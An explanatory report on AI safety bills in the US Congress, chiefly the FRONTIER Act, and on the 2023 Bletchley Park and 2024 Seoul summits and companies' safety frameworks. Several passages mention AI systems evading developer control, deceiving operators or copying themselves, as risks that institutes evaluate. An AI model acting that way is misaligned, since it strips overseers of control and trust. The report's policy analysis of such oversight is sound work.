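# AI safety bills in the US Congress and the global AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024

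## How does a bill become law in Congress, and what can a summit bind anyone to?

AI safety policy deals with the risk that the most capable AI systems will cause deaths or damage on a large scale, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their makers did not intend and cannot stop. Governments began to take up the problem in earnest in 2023. Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, South Korea and Britain held the second in Seoul in May 2024, and both ended in written promises. In the United States, members of Congress have introduced a growing number of bills, but none of those on the most advanced models had become law by early December 2026.

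A bill and a summit text can contain similar provisions, such as a call for AI companies to publish safety plans. They differ in who has to agree before the text takes effect and what happens to anyone who then ignores it.

### The vocabulary of the bills

Recent bills share most of their terms, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines nearly all of them. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Under the bill, a *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the count includes the original training run and any substantial modification, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by training in stages. A *frontier developer*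 is a company that has trained such a model or has started to.

The bill defines *catastrophic risk* narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given help that was not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A stock market crash would not qualify on its losses alone, because the bill excludes the value of equity from "property". A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would not qualify either, because no single incident would reach the threshold.

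The FRONTIER Act counts *loss of control* as a "critical safety incident" but does not define it in its section of definitions. Here it has its ordinary meaning, that an AI system acts outside the control of the people who built it or use it. A *safety framework*, which the bill calls a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. Such a plan normally contains *risk thresholds*, the levels of risk or capability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop.

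In this report, an "AI safety bill" is one whose main provisions address severe risks from advanced models. Such bills are a small part of what Congress calls AI legislation. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* sorts federal bills into five categories, and the one that sounds closest to safety, "Mitigating Harms", includes bills on copyright notices, job-loss reporting and a study of telephone networks. As of August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, had only one entry under enacted legislation, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them.

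Deepfakes of that kind do real harm but are not a severe risk in the sense above, so this report mentions bills on them only in passing. It does the same with bills on children's chatbots, data centers and the export of AI chips. One data center bill, from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, is a borderline case. It would halt construction until Congress passes a law that provides, among much else, for federal safety review of AI products before release. This report still groups it with the other data center bills because its direct subject is buildings and equipment.

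### From introduction to signature

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, and they don't need anyone else's agreement to do so. A House member files the text electronically or puts it in the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor. The bill gets a number, and the Speaker refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. The Senate nearly always refers a bill to a single committee. The FRONTIER Act became H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred the same day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

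Sponsors sometimes first publish a discussion draft, which is bill text without a number or a referral, to collect objections while the text is still easy to change. Trahan and Obernolte did this in June 2026 with *The Great American AI Act* (2026), which contained an early version of the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the day of release that a safety group thought the plan did too little about advanced AI. Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that he had backed the draft so that its drafters "could develop a better bill". The drafters also had a procedural reason to rework it. The draft ran to 269 pages, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that as one bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The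 drafters split it along committee lines.

Most bills then stay in committee for good. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair decides which get attention. The chair may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses testify about the bill's merits, but the rules do not require one. The key step is the markup, a meeting where members propose and vote on amendments. If the bill has enough support, the markup ends with a majority voting to report it to the full chamber. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect that vote to succeed, so a scheduled markup is a good sign for the bill's sponsor.

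Once a committee reports a bill, the full chamber may consider it but doesn't have to. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor. They can use a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Or they can ask the Rules Committee to set terms of debate for the bill, which can then pass by a simple majority. With either procedure, the House can pass a bill quickly if the majority's leaders want it.

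The Senate works differently, because its rules don't let a simple majority end debate on a bill. Senators who oppose a bill can delay it by continuing to talk, or threatening to, a tactic called the filibuster. To end debate, at least 16 senators must sign a cloture motion, the Senate must wait two days of session, and then three-fifths of the whole membership, normally 60 senators, must vote for the motion. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote, which needs only a majority. Senators can also filibuster the motion to take up the bill in the first place. A few kinds of bill, mostly budgetary, are exempt, but a law regulating AI developers would ordinarily need the 60 votes. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026),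 so they will need four more votes even if they all agree.

Unanimous consent avoids all this. A senator asks the chamber to take up and pass a bill at once, and if nobody objects, it passes. One objection is enough to stop it. Often a senator tells the party leader in advance that they object, and the leader does not make the request. This is called a hold. A bill can overcome a hold if it has 60 supporters and a majority leader willing to spend days of floor time on it, but few bills have both.

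The other chamber must then pass exactly the same text. If it makes changes, the two houses trade amendments or appoint a joint committee to settle on one version. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Overrides are rare, and Congress overrode none of President Biden's 13 vetoes in 2023 and 2024, according to the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026), which cover one year each.

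All of this has to happen within one Congress, the two-year period between House elections. The 118th Congress covered 2023 and 2024, and the 119th ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill not enacted by the end of a Congress dies, and "Congress will start over", according to *Bills and Resolutions in Congress*, a UCF library guide. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text, but the bill gets a new number and returns to the committee stage, however far the earlier version got.

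### How often a bill becomes law

The table counts bills and joint resolutions, the two kinds of measure that can become law. The figures up to 2022 come from Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024). For the 118th Congress, the number of measures introduced comes from the Congressional Record, and the number of laws comes from the National Archives' *118th Congress* list.

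| Congress | Introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | 11,416 | 443 | 3.9% |
| 116th (2019–2020) | 14,342 | 344 | 2.4% |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 15,234 | 365 | 2.4% |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 16,554 | 274 | 1.7% |

So the fact that a bill was introduced means very little by itself. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) ranked that Congress the least productive since at least the 1980s and described infighting among House Republicans and brinkmanship at every fiscal deadline. But even in the best of these four Congresses, about 96% of measures did not become law under their own numbers.

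Those figures somewhat overstate how often bills fail. Sponsors often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, which counts as two bills although at most one of them can be signed. More importantly, a bill can become law as part of another bill. The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)*, an essay from the tracking site GovTrack, counted 61 laws in 2025 that together contained 196 bills. If every law of the 118th Congress had contained three bills, the share of bills enacted would still have been only about 5%.

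A bill's odds of becoming law rise sharply once it gets out of committee. In *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, Volden and Wiseman (2024) tracked senators' bills that had cleared a committee or gone straight to the floor. In the 117th Congress, 29% of them became law on their own and another 18% became law as part of larger bills. But more than half of the bills that the House passed and sent to the Senate between 2017 and 2022 died there without a hearing.

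### Bills that ride on other bills

When Congress folds bills into a larger one, it usually chooses legislation it cannot easily let fail, above all the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy every year. The 2025 version ran to 1,259 pages and included 40 other bills, by GovTrack's count. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported that the act also contained rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

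Attaching an AI bill to the defense bill appeals to sponsors because the defense bill will get floor time in any case, and a senator who could have stopped a small AI bill with a quiet hold must now be ready to hold up the whole package. Volden and Wiseman found that the number of senators' bills that got past committee and then became law inside larger packages rose from 36 in the 115th Congress to 102 in the 117th. They also note a drawback, that the bargaining over these packages happens out of sight. A rider still needs the support of the leaders and committee chairs who negotiate the final text, because they can drop it without a public vote.

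### What a summit can bind

A summit text does not have to go through the steps that a bill does. Governments can agree on one within weeks, and it can cover countries and companies that no US statute would reach. How much it binds them depends on the kind of text.

A treaty binds the states that join it under international law. For the United States to join one, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve, a higher bar than cloture. If a state breaks a treaty, the others can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and after a serious breach they can suspend or end their own obligations. They can go to an international court only if the accused state has accepted that court's jurisdiction. Enforcement is therefore uneven, but a breach still violates international law. Neither the Bletchley Park summit nor the Seoul summit produced a treaty.

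Governments at both summits agreed to political declarations, which state shared aims and intentions. A declaration creates no legal duty, so no legislature has to approve it, and a government that ignores it breaks no law. The penalty is embarrassment and perhaps some loss of trust at the next negotiation. A new president can drop a predecessor's declaration, or stop mentioning it, without asking Congress. Declarations can still lead to action, since a government may well do what it said it would and officials can start work based on one, but the text gives nobody a way to make them continue.

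A company's voluntary commitment is even weaker in that the company can usually rewrite it, and no court can enforce it as such. But it is slightly stronger in another respect, because American companies are subject to general laws against deception. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and investors can sue over misleading statements that mattered to the share price, so a company that advertised a safety framework while secretly disregarding it would be taking a legal risk. Those laws punish deception rather than unsafe models, so a company that openly abandoned its framework would have much less to fear from them.

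Legislation can turn that promise into a legal duty. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and to pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they had followed it. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework. A developer could still change its framework, but it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days of any major change, and the new version would also be binding.

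## What did governments agree at Bletchley Park in 2023?

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm and pledged to study the problem together. The United States and China both joined this agreement, the Bletchley Declaration, which is not legally binding. The next day, a smaller group that did not include China backed government testing of new models before release. Britain and the United States each founded an institute to do such testing, and Britain commissioned an international scientific report.

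### Why Britain called the summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave his reasons for the summit in a speech a week earlier (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, help criminals with cyberattacks and fraud and, in the least likely but most extreme case, escape human control. He told people not to lose sleep over that last risk. But he said that only the developers were testing their models for safety, and he did not want them "marking their own homework" when they had an incentive to move fast.

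Sunak said the government would not "rush to regulate", because it could not write sensible rules for something it did not yet understand. He also had national ambitions that seemed at odds with this caution. That summer he had said he wanted Britain to become the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit*.

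The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), focused the agenda on two risks, misuse (such as help with biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control. The government's attendee list, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 27 governments besides Britain's, seven multilateral organizations, 40 companies and related bodies, and 46 academic and civil society organizations. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba and Tencent from China.

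### The dispute over China

Britain at first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", according to the Financial Times. In September 2023, Foreign Secretary James Cleverly confirmed that China was welcome. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations, according to HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*.

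Several members of Sunak's Conservative Party objected to his invitation to China. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, asked him to cancel it. She argued that the Chinese state used technology to oppress its people and that nobody could reasonably expect it to keep to the summit's agreements. The former party leader Iain Duncan Smith said the policy "smells of appeasement". Bob Seely, who also wanted a tougher line on China, called the invitation broadly good news, but accepted that China might find out what others were doing and then go its own way. AI minister Jonathan Berry addressed that concern in City AM's *UK minister*, saying that the meeting would discuss safety and that Britain would share technical advances only with allies.

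China was due to attend only the first day. Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui spoke at the opening on November 1, and China joined the Declaration. Britain left China off the list of participants for November 2, but the Chinese science ministry said Wu also attended a ministerial meeting that day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The ministry would not explain why China did not back that day's statement on testing.

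Truss's prediction is hard to check because the Declaration contains almost nothing that a government could clearly break. The joint signature also settled little between the United States and China. Two weeks earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China, and Wu told the summit that all nations had a right to develop AI. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it would be a mistake to think the two countries were coming together on AI. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons without having good relations.

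### The Declaration, clause by clause

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, opens with the benefits of AI. The signatories affirm that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and note that people already use it in housing, employment, education, health care and justice.

The governments next address the risks in those everyday areas. They agree that human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy need attention, as does AI's capacity to manipulate content or deceive people. They call these issues "critically important" but promise little new action on them, and mostly welcome existing work elsewhere.

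The main clause of the text is about frontier AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models, plus some narrower systems, that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. This definition changes as the technology advances, unlike the fixed count of computing operations in the FRONTIER Act. The signatories warn that people may misuse the models on purpose or lose control of them through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They are especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse.

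The strongest sentence in the Bletchley Declaration says "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration does not define "catastrophic" or estimate how likely such harm is or when it might happen. It does not use the word "extinction", although Sunak had quoted an expert statement about it a week before. But by including "or unintentional", 28 governments accepted that a model might do enormous damage without any terrorist or hostile state behind it.

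The signatories "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks and to bring in more countries. But they agree that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and that each may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. Governments could therefore sign whether they wanted strict rules or none. The signatories also favor helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

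In the Bletchley Declaration, governments affirm that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. They "encourage" developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. Companies were not parties to the Declaration, and they made more specific promises only at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

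The governments' own undertakings come at the end. They will:

- identify the risks that concern them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them;
- develop national policies based on risk, including more transparency from developers, better tests and more expertise inside government;
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- keep talking, and meet again in 2024.

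The Bletchley Declaration gives a date only for the next meeting. It does not limit what companies may train or release, require tests, set a budget, or make anyone responsible for checking whether governments do what they said they would. It also omits military AI and the open release of models, though participants raised both at the summit.

The 28 countries were Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also joined, so some accounts give the number as 29. New Zealand joined on October 23, 2024.

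### Testing models before release

The statement of November 2 had fewer backers. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also names ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

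In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that these governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. The statement itself is more cautious. Governments recognize their "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models built in their countries, both before and after release. They "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in the expertise needed, and will plan to share results with other countries where it is safe. The statement also says that developers have a responsibility to test their own models, but no company promises in it to hand over a model by a certain date or to hold back one that performs badly in testing.

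The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives a firmer version. It says the companies "agreed that they would support" independent testing of the next iteration of their models, and it welcomes their commitments to let Britain's new institute test models before release. So the companies seem to have promised access, but the promise is recorded in the host's words rather than their own.

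Participants also discussed tougher ideas and left them for later summits. Several thought governments would eventually have to turn voluntary commitments into law. Another suggestion was to presume, at least in some circumstances, that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, so that it would have to pass "gates" before release. These gates would have attached consequences to test results, which the November 2 statement did not do. Governments might also test models early in training, when a developer could still change course easily.

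### The companies' safety policies

Britain had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on October 27. Inflection also published its policies. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the request covered nine areas, including security, outside reports of vulnerabilities and the monitoring of misuse.

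The most important area was "responsible capability scaling", the UK government's term for a safety framework with risk thresholds. The framework would specify, among other things, whom to notify if a risk appeared. The government also published a paper on good practice, which companies did not have to follow, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

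Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues quickly compared the first six policies with the 42 practices in that paper. Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed to meet. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had already published a policy on capability scaling. The researchers scored documents, so the results don't show how the companies behaved. Meta lost many of its points on security and misuse monitoring, where its open release of models counted against it because a developer has less control over a model once others can download it.

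In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, called most of the government's requests fine but objected that they left out independent risk assessment.

### Two institutes and a scientific report

Sunak launched the British AI Safety Institute on November 2. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team in which Britain had already invested £100 million. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would evaluate advanced models, research AI safety and share information between governments, companies and researchers. Its first evaluations would examine whether models could help attackers or harm society, how strong their safeguards were, and whether they had abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving their operators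 or copying themselves.

Part of the case for a public body was that testing whether a model could help build a weapon takes knowledge that governments do not share with companies. But the institute was "not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe and had no responsibility for release decisions. If it found something alarming, it could warn ministers and the developer, and the developer would decide what to do.

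The US Department of Commerce announced the American institute to coincide with the summit, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It would evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and work with its British counterpart. It would also support the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that week. The administration created the institute without a new act of Congress, so a later administration could change its purpose the same way. Both institutes have since changed their names.

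Sunak got the idea for the scientific report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, to lead the writing. The countries at the summit agreed in the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) to support an independent review of existing research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. Representatives of those countries would advise Bengio, and Britain would provide the staff. The report would make no policy recommendations, and Bengio's team was to finish it before the next summit. It became the International AI Safety Report.

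China supported this project but did not join the testing statement, perhaps because a summary of research requires less of a government than access to its companies' models. An expert quoted by the University of Oxford thought the report could do for AI what the IPCC does for climate, provided it worked faster.

### Complaints about the agenda and the guest list

Many people thought Britain had focused on the wrong risks and invited too many of the wrong guests. Days before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, noted criticism of the event's "narrow cast list" and "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry bodies attending had their headquarters in the United States, and that 18 of the 34 technology companies were large, established firms.

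US Vice President Kamala Harris took up part of this complaint in a speech in London on the summit's first day. She argued that the harm is "existential" for a person who loses access to health care, or who goes to prison because of faulty facial recognition (The National, 2023). She wanted governments to deal with the "full spectrum" of threats.

The organizers left out bias, misinformation and mass automation. In their introduction to the summit, they wrote that these issues mattered but that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to handle them. They limited the number of guests to keep the discussion focused, and held four events with British institutions beforehand to hear from more people. In the Chair's Summary, they wrote that work on frontier risks did not rule out work on present harms, and that participants wanted both tackled with the same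 urgency.

Their point about duplication has some merit, since the Council of Europe, for example, was already negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. The complaint about the guest list is only partly fair. Academic and civil society organizations outnumbered industry bodies on the list, and they included the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which are known for work on present harms. But the list included no trade unions, and only governments and companies endorsed the statement on testing on November 2.

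## What did companies and governments promise in Seoul in 2024?

At the Seoul summit of May 21–22, 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. Governments promised less. Ten countries and the European Union said they wanted their safety institutes to work together, and 27 countries and the EU planned to determine when a model's risks become severe. None of these promises is legally binding.

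### The companies and their deadline

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's first day. Nine of the 16 companies that agreed to them were based in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China).

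Companies without a safety framework had to publish one by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. Three days earlier, the British government added four companies to the list, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported: the chip designer Nvidia, the California start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba and Tencent did not sign, though both had attended the Bletchley Park summit and had invested in Zhipu and MiniMax.

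The basic idea was older than the Seoul summit. Britain had asked developers about "responsible capability scaling" before the Bletchley Park summit, and the good practice the UK government described at the time included being ready to pause if safeguards were not in place. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted one later that year. In Seoul, 14 more companies committed to the idea, including several that had never published anything like it.

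### The eight commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, shows that the short text groups eight numbered commitments under three "outcomes". The commitments cover only frontier AI, which the text defines much as the Bletchley Declaration did, by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. A company whose models had fallen well behind could therefore argue that the promises no longer applied to it. The frameworks must focus on "severe risks", but the text does not define these or give an example.

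Outcome 1 is that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively. In commitment I, they promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessments should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well its safeguards work and, where appropriate, the results of outside tests.

Under Commitment II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, checks whether a model has passed them, and monitors how close it is. The company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also take input from "trusted actors", including, as appropriate, its home government (that of the country where it is headquartered). A threshold too vague to test would not comply, because under the text "It should be possible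 to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

Under commitment III, companies explain how they will choose and apply safeguards. These include changing how the model behaves and protecting the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.)

Under Commitment IV, which contains the best-known promise, companies set out what they will do when a model meets or exceeds a threshold, and they continue to develop and deploy it only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under Commitment V, they keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments.

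Outcome 2, on accountability, has one commitment. Companies promise to follow the first five commitments and to assign people, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work (VI). Under Outcome 3, on transparency, they promise to report publicly, with exceptions, on how they have implemented the commitments (VII), and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and in checking whether companies follow their frameworks (VIII).

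The companies also affirmed existing good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses, guarding against theft by insiders, and helping users recognize AI-generated images and audio. The text allows each company's approach to "evolve", so a company can rewrite its framework without breaking its commitments, provided that it publishes the changes and its reasons.

### A worked example: help with biological weapons

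Suppose a company adopts the threshold in Amazon's framework, one of 12 compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the AI testing nonprofit METR. A model reaches this threshold when it could guide a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by giving material help beyond what public research and tools provide. The example below uses only the biological part.

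Before training a new model, the company publishes the threshold and explains it (II). It might say why it chose non-experts and describe a case, such as a person with no laboratory training who follows the model's instructions to grow and release a dangerous pathogen. The threshold should also align with international agreements that the company's home government has joined. The Biological Weapons Convention is the obvious one here, but it bans the weapons themselves and doesn't define how much help from a model is too much. The company also writes down which safeguards it would use and how it would choose them (III).

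During training, the company tests early versions of the model where it considers this appropriate (I). In an uplift trial, for example, one group of novices attempts relevant tasks with the model's help while another has only the internet. If the first group does slightly better, the company records that the model is getting closer to the threshold (II). According to METR, OpenAI reported a result like this when it found that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The company does not have to slow down at this point, but it would be foolish to delay building the safeguards.

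Then a test shows that novices with the model can do what the threshold describes. The company has to follow the process it wrote under commitment IV. It can't release the model as it is, but it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add programs that screen questions and answers, and tighten security around the weights. Then it tests again, with experts trying to get around the safeguards. If it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, it can release the model.

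Anthropic did something close to this in 2025. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model helped with weapons enough to require stronger safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards.

If the safeguards keep failing, the company must not deploy the model or continue developing it. Halting development matters because a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards. Companies left out this requirement more often than the one on deployment. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the 12 frameworks, and Amazon's was not among them.

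The remaining commitments apply throughout. The company needs staff with the authority and resources to run the tests and act on the results (VI), and it should keep improving the tests, since a weak test could miss a dangerous ability (V). It reports publicly on what it did, but could show the test questions only to its home government, since they might help someone build a weapon (VII). It also states whether outside experts checked its work (VIII).

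### What the companies decide for themselves

Companies set their own thresholds without needing anyone's approval, and the thresholds differ enough that one company might accept a model that another would reject. METR's comparison shows that OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices against the tools available in 2021. Amazon measures against other public research and tools, a baseline that could rise as rivals release better models. For biology and chemistry, xAI bases release on a model's safeguards rather than its ability, and requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions.

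Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, saying the new version would better track the threat it was worried about. That may well be an improvement, since nobody knew in 2023 exactly which abilities would matter most. But the Seoul commitments give outsiders no way to block a change that weakens a threshold.

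The company also judges whether its model has crossed the threshold. Commitment IV lets companies proceed "only if they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The evidence can be hard to interpret even for a careful company. Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Another company with the same results and a release date to meet might have been less candid about its doubts, and the public would have had little way of knowing.

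Much of the evidence can stay private. Companies may withhold information if they judge that publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate". For most of the original signatories, that means the US government, so Britain's AI Safety Institute got no particular right to their evidence. Commitment VIII is weaker still, because it requires a company to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", and the company could comply by saying that they are not.

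There was already reason to doubt that companies would voluntarily give governments access to their models. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models before release, but three had not yet given the British institute that access, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

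Some of the commitments' supporters did not think they were enough. In the UK government's press release praising the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped the deal would lay the foundation for national regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether each company was doing enough. That depends on companies publishing specific frameworks. By METR's count, only 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the frameworks' promises too vague to tell whether companies had kept them.

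### What the leaders signed

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders on May 21. They invited the other G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, the EU and the United Nations, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Samsung, according to Michigan Public (2024). The G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU signed the resulting *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The same governments had backed the testing statement at Bletchley Park.

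China was absent again. South Korea's presidential office said beforehand that China did not plan to join the leaders' session. But *The AI Seoul Summit*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the organizers had invited China only to the ministers' meeting the next day.

The Seoul Declaration covers more topics than the Bletchley Declaration but has less about catastrophic risk. The leaders describe safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, and they also address human rights, digital divides, the environment and the UN's development goals. One sentence covers the responsibility of frontier developers, and in it the leaders "note" the companies' new commitments. In diplomatic language, "note" is less approving than "welcome", the word they used for their own agreement on safety science. CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that the wider agenda diluted what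 had made the first summit distinctive.

The agreement on safety science is an annex to the declaration with the same 11 signatories, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The leaders intended to make their countries' methods for studying AI safety more compatible. They listed steps that this "may include":

- sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks;
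- monitoring harms and safety incidents;
- exchanging tests and data, or creating them together.

They also stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The UK government's announcement, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, put this more firmly, saying that the agreement had committed nations to work together to launch the network. The statement itself gives no launch date, budget or list of participating institutes.

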